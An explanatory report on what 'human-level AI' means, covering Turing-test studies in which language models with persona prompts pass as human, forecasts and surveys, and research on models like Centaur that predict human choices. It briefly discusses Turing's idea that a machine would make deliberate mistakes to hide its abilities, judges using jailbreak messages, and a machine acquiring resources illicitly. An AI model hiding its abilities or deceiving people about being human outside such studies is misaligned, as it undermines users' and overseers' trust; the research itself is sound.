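# Human-level AI by two measures: imitating people and doing the work an economy needs

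## What does it mean for a machine to be human-level?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a person can do. Researchers have treated it as a goal since the field began in the mid-1950s, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they have not agreed on how to tell when a machine has reached it. Two measures are common. A machine is human-level by the imitation measure if people cannot tell its behavior from a person's, and by the work measure if it can do the jobs people are paid to do.

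A machine can meet one measure and miss the other. Katja Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, gives the example of a toaster. Early on, someone presumably held bread near a fire, judged how done it was and adjusted it. A toaster replaces that small piece of mental labour by holding the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time, but it doesn't resemble a person. Conversely, a program that chats convincingly as a student may be useless at keeping a company's accounts.

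### Imitation: Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation measure to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, and he found that absurd.

Turing's substitute began as a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, the woman tries to help, and both type their replies so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, so the contest became machine against human. This game led to the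 Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must say which partner is human. In the three-party form, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time.

Turing restricted the game to text because he wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator could still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness in his example pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

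In Turing's imitation game, a machine does better if its arithmetic is slow and sometimes wrong. Turing explained that a machine built for the game would make mistakes deliberately, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. The game therefore measures how closely a machine resembles a person, and a machine may have to hide an ability in order to do well.

Turing recognized that a machine might lose the imitation game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking is very different from a person's. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. He therefore treated success in the game as evidence of intelligence, but thought failure showed little.

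Turing argued that we should judge machines the way we judge each other. Nobody has direct access to another person's thoughts, and he wrote that it is usual to adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". An examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has only memorised it. Turing thought that a machine whose answers held up under the same questioning should get the same credit. According to an introduction to the paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, his friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing intended it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade people to take the possibility of intelligent machines seriously.

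Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine would then fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. He did not set this figure as a pass mark.

Modern language models pass some versions of the Turing test. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a reason to look for another standard. It argues that the test often reveals how easy people are to fool, and that what a machine can do matters more for its effects on the world. This is a fair criticism of the test as a guide to economic impact, but it has less force when the goal is to measure imitation itself, such as whether a machine could stand in for a person in a conversation.

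### Work: AGI and high-level machine intelligence

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs it could do acceptably would measure its progress (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024).

The best-known economic definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see two merits in this definition, because it does not depend on how the machine works inside and economic value offers a possible yardstick. They also see a gap, because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, although part of their value shows up in sales of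 books and films or in a chief executive's success. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that defining intelligence by economic value already involves a value judgment about which activities count.

People who use the same definition can still disagree about whether a model meets it. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not, because it could not yet do some useful mental tasks, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

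Surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, coined it because they found that "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and met with resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

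Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts adopted a stricter definition for a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and kept it in later rounds. The largest of these, in the autumn of 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI has this stricter sense from here on.

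The definition comes with two instructions. Respondents should "think feasibility, not adoption", so a task counts once machines could do it, even if nobody uses them for it. Respondents should also ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage. The survey's example is acceptance as a jury member. A machine might be ineligible for a jury even if it weighed evidence better than any juror, but that would not count against it. The second instruction keeps HLMI from being impossible by definition, but respondents must still decide for themselves which other tasks resemble jury service.

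Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades, so a forecast for "human-level" machines means little without the exact question. The same survey asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation or something close to it. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that respondents may have thought only of physical work when asked about occupations, or may have considered adoption rather than feasibility despite the instruction.

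### What the definitions leave open

AI Impacts (2014) keeps a reference page on the term "human-level AI" that lists the choices involved in defining it. The most consequential is how to treat cost. A machine that can do everything a person can do but costs ten billion dollars a year to run is human-level *at any cost*, though no employer would use it. A machine is human-level *at human cost* if it also costs no more than a person and can be used in the same situations.

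Each version matters for different purposes. A single, very expensive machine is enough to raise concerns about how people will react to the first such machine, or whether it might acquire resources by illicit means. For wages, jobs or very fast economic growth, the human-cost version matters, because firms will not replace workers with machines that cost more. The expensive machine could arrive years before the affordable one, and AI Impacts finds no reliable way to estimate the delay.

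People also differ on which human traits a machine must have to count as human-level. Few care whether it looks human. Many require it to have a person's economically valuable skills, but some writers mean something narrower, such as the ability to do AI research.

It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a skill. AI Impacts describes hypothetical machines that replace every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are much cheaper but slightly worse in some respects. If such machines do not count as human-level, machines could replace every worker without ever reaching human level. Counting them makes it hard to draw a line, because buyers already prefer many machine-made products to what a person would make, and nobody calls the machines that make them human-level.

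AI Impacts argues that a definition of human-level AI sets the bar too high if it demands success in *all* economically useful skills. A machine could fail to meet that definition by losing some waiting jobs only because a small group of customers prefers human waiters, which AI Impacts says would make little difference to anything.

Two other surveys used numbers to try to settle such points. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, which used the same initials, HLMI, for "human-level machine intelligence". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's poll of an expert panel in April and May 2026. The table lists their definitions alongside the others.

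| Definition | Share of the work | Standard to beat | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: HLMI | Most human professions | A typical human (equalling is enough) | None |
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*: HLMI | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid for the task in 2019 | None |
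| OpenAI: AGI | Most economically valuable work | Humans | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour |

The panel's definition is the most exact of the five, and it leaves out physical work. AGI at first covered any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. As robotics fell behind, researchers narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

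In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped working, instead of comparing machines and workers task by task. In every major sector the loss has always been 100%, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. She calls the point where machines alone could barely keep some production going "adequacy". At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. The slightly worse haircut is not a problem for this approach, which measures only what the sector produces. But the method still requires deciding which sectors matter and what counts as their output.

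### Why the last skill matters so much

In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) pointed out that the term also misleadingly suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing. A machine whose skills develop independently and at different rates will be far ahead of people in many skills by the time it has them all. Her example was arithmetic, at which a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any human.

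Let *t*ᵢ be the year in which machines match people at skill *i*. If human-level AI must match people at every skill, it arrives in year *T*, the latest of all the *t*ᵢ. By then machines have had *T* − *t*ᵢ years to improve further at skill *i*, and only the last skill they matched is still near the human level. Machines had already passed people at arithmetic when Turing wrote in 1950. If they matched the last human skill in 2030, they would have been ahead at arithmetic for at least eighty years.

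The size of these leads depends on Grace's condition that skills develop independently. A machine that learned new skills as readily as a person does might pick up many of the missing ones at almost the same time. So far progress has been uneven. In 2026 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the abilities of current systems "highly jagged" and concluded that machines could meet some definitions of AGI long before others.

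If a machine must have every human skill to count as human-level, the date it qualifies depends on the skill that is hardest to automate, even if that skill has little to do with why people want to predict the date. AI Impacts warns that the predicted effects of human-level AI, such as people losing their jobs to it, may occur before any machine technically meets the definition.

Two questions remain. One is how well machines can now imitate people, including whether they can pass for human in conversation and whether they can reproduce people's choices or a particular person's answers. The other is whether the economic measure should include every human skill or only those that an economy run by machines would need.

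Reading a bedtime story to a child is a useful test case for both measures. Parents do it unpaid, a nanny may do it for wages, and the child may care a lot about who is reading. Machines that could run every farm, factory and laboratory but could not do this would fall short of "every task", yet production might not suffer.

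## Can people tell a machine from a person in conversation?

In short text chats, people usually cannot tell a machine from a person, as long as someone has told the machine what kind of person to play. The best evidence comes from three-party Turing tests run by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Their first results appeared in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds an experiment with longer conversations.

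### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side, sending one message of up to 300 characters at a time. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which partner was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The machine's replies arrived after a short delay that grew with the length of the messages, so instant answers did not give it away. The two groups played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

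Four systems played the role of the machine. Three were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and answers by fixed rules.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it facts that the human players would know, such as recent news and what the study paid. The fuller set added a persona prompt, which told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and liked slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

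The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
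| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in almost three out of four games when it had the persona prompt. Without the persona, its win rate fell by half, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5 still passed, because every program needs instructions of some kind and a language model with no prompt would fail by admitting to being an AI.

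In most earlier tests, the judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Scores from these two-party tests are hard to interpret because a more suspicious judge lowers everyone's score. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises one such test, in which judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of chats, but took real people for human only 66% of the time. The three-party form removes this problem because the judge knows that exactly one partner is human. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people talk, which makes the machine's task harder. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in previous three-party tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

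A pass is also hard to establish statistically. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Judges clicking at random would also produce a win rate of 50%. ELIZA, which served as a check on this, had a win rate far below chance in both groups, which shows that the judges were trying and could spot a poor imitator.

GPT-4.5 with the persona also met a stricter standard. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so the result does not rest on a failure to detect a difference. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. It beat chance on Prolific, but it won 49 of 108 games against the undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%.

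### What judges asked and what they relied on

Small talk came up in 61% of the games, usually about the other person's day or job. The judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked outright whether the partner was human in 19%. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems in Turing's examples.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were popular but among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily write about things like being in love because they have learned from a great deal of writing about them. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

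Judges mostly explained their choices by citing writing style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a partner to be a person was that they did not know something "that any AI should know". Some judges thought ELIZA was the person because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions and did better with almost every type of question. They were also talking to fellow students, so they could bring up campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

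### Do longer conversations help?

Five minutes gives an interrogator little time to detect a machine, so for the published paper Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 Prolific participants. A typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games, LLaMa 55.6% and ELIZA 16.8%. Both language models passed, though GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant.

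The extra time may have helped the judges slightly. In the five-minute games on Prolific, LLaMa's win rate was 64.7% and ELIZA's was 27.4%, and both rates were roughly ten points lower in the longer games. LLaMa's drop could be due to chance, and Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and the judges' accuracy within the fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the cause is unclear. The undergraduates, who had been harder to fool, did not take part in the longer games.

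More text does not always make judging easier. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real online group discussions from generated ones. Their accuracy improved at first as the discussions grew longer, but at 16 posts it was close to chance, possibly because they had trouble paying attention to such a long thread.

Jones and Bergen think that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding. Games in a Finnish test lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the comparison is misleading because each player judged one conversation while answering questions in another, and the typical judge asked only five questions.

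### Tests in Finnish, in groups and in speech

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected their machine to fail. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. Finns had also been hard to imitate in earlier games between people, in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland struggled to pass as members of the majority.

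In May 2026, researchers ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. The judge sent each question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together and chose the one they thought was the human's. Seventeen final verdicts were correct (47%) and sixteen were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges were so unsure.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona prompt. It wrote instructions to play a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes casually, sometimes hesitates or forgets things, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added one instruction, that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a possible clue.

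The judges' identification ratio is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all verdicts. A judge who guesses scores 0 on average, and one who is always right scores 1. Here the ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03, but with so few games the margin of error is about 0.33 in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with judges who are right twice as often as they are wrong. The test also had no weak machine like ELIZA to show that the judges could spot one. For both reasons, it is weaker evidence of a pass than the American test.

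In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Fifteen of those judgments were wrong and only two were correct. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

People were better at spotting machines in a group-chat study, but the machines in it were weaker. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many people were in the room. Afterwards, both the people and the AI agents had to say which of the others were human. People were right 72% of the time and the AI agents 47%.

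These agents ran on fairly small, freely available models, yet about half of the participants whom people marked as human were machines. This happened even though 13 of the 17 people worked in computing and the agents did not chat like people. The agents' messages were more than three times as long on average, and each agent sent about three and a half times as many. They also made half as many spelling mistakes.

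Before these tests, the online game *Human or Not?* had produced similar results with two-party chats. It attracted more than 1.5 million users in its first month in 2023, according to Di Maio and colleagues. After two-minute chats, players correctly identified their partner 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

Machines have been much less convincing in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and played the recordings to 397 listeners. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They correctly identified real people 87% of the time in English recordings and 70% of the time in Chinese ones. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but spoke with too regular a rhythm and left out the "ums",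 hedges and breaths of ordinary speech. Li and colleagues collected these judgments by September 2025, and voice systems may have improved since.

### Is there still a difference to find?

Judges might fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's writing has become the same as a person's, or because they overlook differences that remain. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using single written answers instead of conversations. People and models read short stories involving, for example, a lie, irony or a misunderstanding, then explained what a character was thinking or doing. The models were not told to sound human. The researchers kept only correct explanations, so that mistakes could not reveal who wrote them. They then showed each of 3,824 people one pair of answers and asked half to find the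 human's answer and half to find the AI's.

A simple statistical model could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. Accuracy fell to about 93% for GPT-5, so the newer model wrote more like a person, but its answers were still easy to identify with the right clues.

The human judges did not use them well. Zhao and colleagues measured performance by a quantity called sensitivity:

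*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is how often judges choose the first answer when it is the one they are looking for, *F* is how often they choose it when it is not, and *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of zero. Judges looking for the AI's answer scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5, while those looking for the human's answer scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5.

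Part of the decline came from judges still giving weight to the length of answers. Length had been a good guide with GPT-4, which wrote longer answers than people, but GPT-5's answers were about as short as people's or shorter. Judges made little use of GPT-5's dense punctuation and lack of typing errors. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it used those features well and scored about 2 on both tasks. GPT-4 had been a poor judge, usually picking the machine's answer when its task was to find the human's.

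Machines can also be better than people at telling a machine from a person in real conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair was with a human. Jones worked on both studies. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 76% of the time. The people who had held these conversations had been right 55% of the time.

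The persona prompt made a large difference to some of these judges:

| Judge | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, but it identified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA is obviously a machine to anyone who follows the conversation, but it does not write like a language model.

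The judge models may have succeeded partly because they are newer than the models they judged. Hager and colleagues note that the judges' training data may have included text by those older models. The judges might be worse at identifying models of their own generation.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that giving a language model a persona description did little to hide its text from a trained classifier. Giving it examples of how people write lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6%, and retrieving relevant context lowered it by a further 2 to 10%. Personas therefore seem mainly to make text sound the way readers expect a person to sound, while leaving many statistical signs that a machine wrote it.

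### Would practised judges do better?

If there are clues, people might learn to find them. Jones and Bergen's judges had no training and were not told after each round whether they had been right. The judges reported how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither predicted accuracy in any of the three studies, but being familiar with chatbots is not the same as having practice at detecting them.

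Other studies suggest that experience does help. In Li and colleagues' speech test, listeners who knew the most about AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew the least. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on written answers, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer but no better at finding the human's. Practice had a clearer effect in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), in which middle-school pupils played a group game with a hidden AI player. Their odds of identifying it rose by about a fifth with each round. On the second day they needed fewer rounds, and more of them tried to exploit the AI's limitations.

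Specialist knowledge may also help people tell a machine from a person. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Trained judges would therefore probably beat the ones in the main test, but by how much is uncertain. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, giving judges feedback and rewarding correct answers. Any advantage might also be temporary, because people's clues can go out of date when a new model appears, as happened to the judges who kept relying on length. Li and colleagues, however, expect the test to become harder for machines as the public gets used to AI.

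### Style or thought?

Another objection is that although machines pass, this may not show much about their intelligence. Judges relied heavily on slang, typing errors and tone, which a model can copy without reasoning well. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which is not the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. The win rates support this objection, since ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system.

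Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot be the whole explanation. A machine might lose because of a superficial slip, but to win half its games it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the contest was uneven. The people were being themselves, while the machine played a character the researchers had picked for its success. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the people might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also accept that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a human. GPT-4.5 could therefore beat real people, many of whom presumably did not fit that idea very well.

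Segersven and Henttonen defend the test by arguing that talking like a member of a community takes knowledge that people normally gain only by spending years in it, so calling a pass "surface mimicry" underrates what the machine has done. On their view, the test measures competence in one community at a time, so a model that passes among Finnish adults could still fail among climbers.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. They do not claim that it measures general intelligence, and neither defence shows that it does.

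### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a much longer version of the Turing test by 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules that call for three judges, three human participants and one computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, so the interviews take 24 hours in total. All the candidates may invent their life stories. A committee with one member from each side of the wager and a neutral third member chooses the judges, so it could pick experts.

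The computer must meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Second, when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The second condition is strict because even a computer exactly as convincing as the people would finish in the top two only about half the time, or somewhat more often with ties.

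Each interview is eight times as long as the longest conversations in Jones and Bergen's study, so their results do not settle the bet. Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. When supporters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced in 2014 that it had passed a Turing test, he did not claim to have won the bet, and he published a conversation with the chatbot to show its failings.

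Forecasters disagree about who will win the bet. On the prediction site Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in Kurzweil's favour in October 2025, with 525 participants. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, two markets on the bet, listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at only 52% and 55% in November 2025.

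Forecasts for similar tests outside the bet are just as far apart. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a central estimate of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. In May 2026, Manifold's *AGI When?* gave an expected year of 2046 for a high-quality adversarial test, for which the bet's rules are one suggested standard. The expected year is an average, so a few very late guesses can raise it by many years. The Metaculus estimates predate the fifteen-minute and Finnish results and so do not reflect them.

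## Can models reproduce what people, or one particular person, would do?

A machine can pass for human in conversation without behaving like anyone in particular. But researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents or experimental subjects need models that give the answers real people would have given. Current models usually get a group's average answer roughly right, but they understate how much people differ. They predict one person's answers little better than a guess based on simple facts such as age, income and politics.

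### Averages, spread and individuals

A model can try to reproduce the average response of a group, the spread of responses within it, or the response of one person. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1.6 |
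| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |

Both models get the average exactly right. Model A predicts the same rating for everyone, so it misses the spread and gets nobody's rating right. Model B reproduces the spread perfectly but is even further off on individuals, because it predicts that the people who dislike the proposal will like it and vice versa. A company could use either model to estimate the average, but only Model B to estimate how divided people are, and neither to predict what Person 1 thinks.

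### Centaur

Psychologists usually build a separate mathematical model for each kind of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover every kind with a single model called Centaur. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

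The team rewrote each experiment as plain text that describes what a participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, as if picking between slot machines. Others test memory, planning or decisions under risk. Training scored Centaur only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, so it learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

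For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur read a held-out participant's record up to a given choice, including all of that person's earlier choices, and gave a probability to each option. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of choices and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives two options 50% each scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave about 64% to the option the person chose. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and the psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

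Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, and another added a third option to a task that Centaur had seen with two. Centaur beat both Llama and a specialised model in both experiments. It also beat Llama on a set of logic problems, though there was no specialised model to compare it with.

These scores show how well Centaur predicts a real person's next choice when it can see what that person has done so far. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test of imitation, in which Centaur made every choice itself and worked from its own earlier choices. In the "horizon task", which measures how people balance trying new options against using the best one they know, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, some people plan ahead, some repeat what worked last time,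 and others do some of both. Repeated runs of Centaur produced a similar mix, so it reproduced some of the variation between people as well as their average.

### What critics say about Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran their own simulations and came to a less favourable conclusion in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They use a simple game to explain why a model can predict people well but imitate them poorly. One option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the odds swap without warning. People notice after several rounds and switch. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds, because people rarely switch. But if it plays the game itself, it tends to stick with the same option long after the odds have changed.

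Centaur had a similar problem. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some of its 32 runs it never adapted. Llama predicted less accurately in this game but switched more like people do. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do after the sorting rule changed.

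The two teams therefore disagree about the horizon task, which may be partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed over the course of a game. The second comparison is more demanding, because a model can earn a human-like total without making human-like choices along the way. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic and describes data from recent versions of Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behavior, but it still calls for continual checks against new human data.

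Other critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend much on the experiments themselves. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised models in some tasks even when they removed the task description. In other tasks, it lost to the specialised models once they removed the participant's earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain part of Centaur's success.

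In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, although it did better with the true instructions. Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

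The "J" test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it first appears. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant in the record was plainly not pressing J every time. A person asked to make the same prediction would probably ignore the false instruction too. Results with the instructions deleted are harder to dismiss, but they are also ambiguous, because the rest of the record often reveals the task.

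Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions about this critique before publication. The most direct answer comes from an independent team, Oh and Gobet (2026). In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, they trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed information piece by piece from the records of around thirty experiments. The earlier critiques had each covered four. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore cannot explain these models' predictions. They did not run this test on Centaur, but several of their models predict as well as their reproduction of Centaur.

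Their results also suggest that training on millions of choices teaches a model much more about particular experiments than about how people behave in new ones. A model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants in familiar experiments. But on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen trained models did better than the best ordinary language model in the study.

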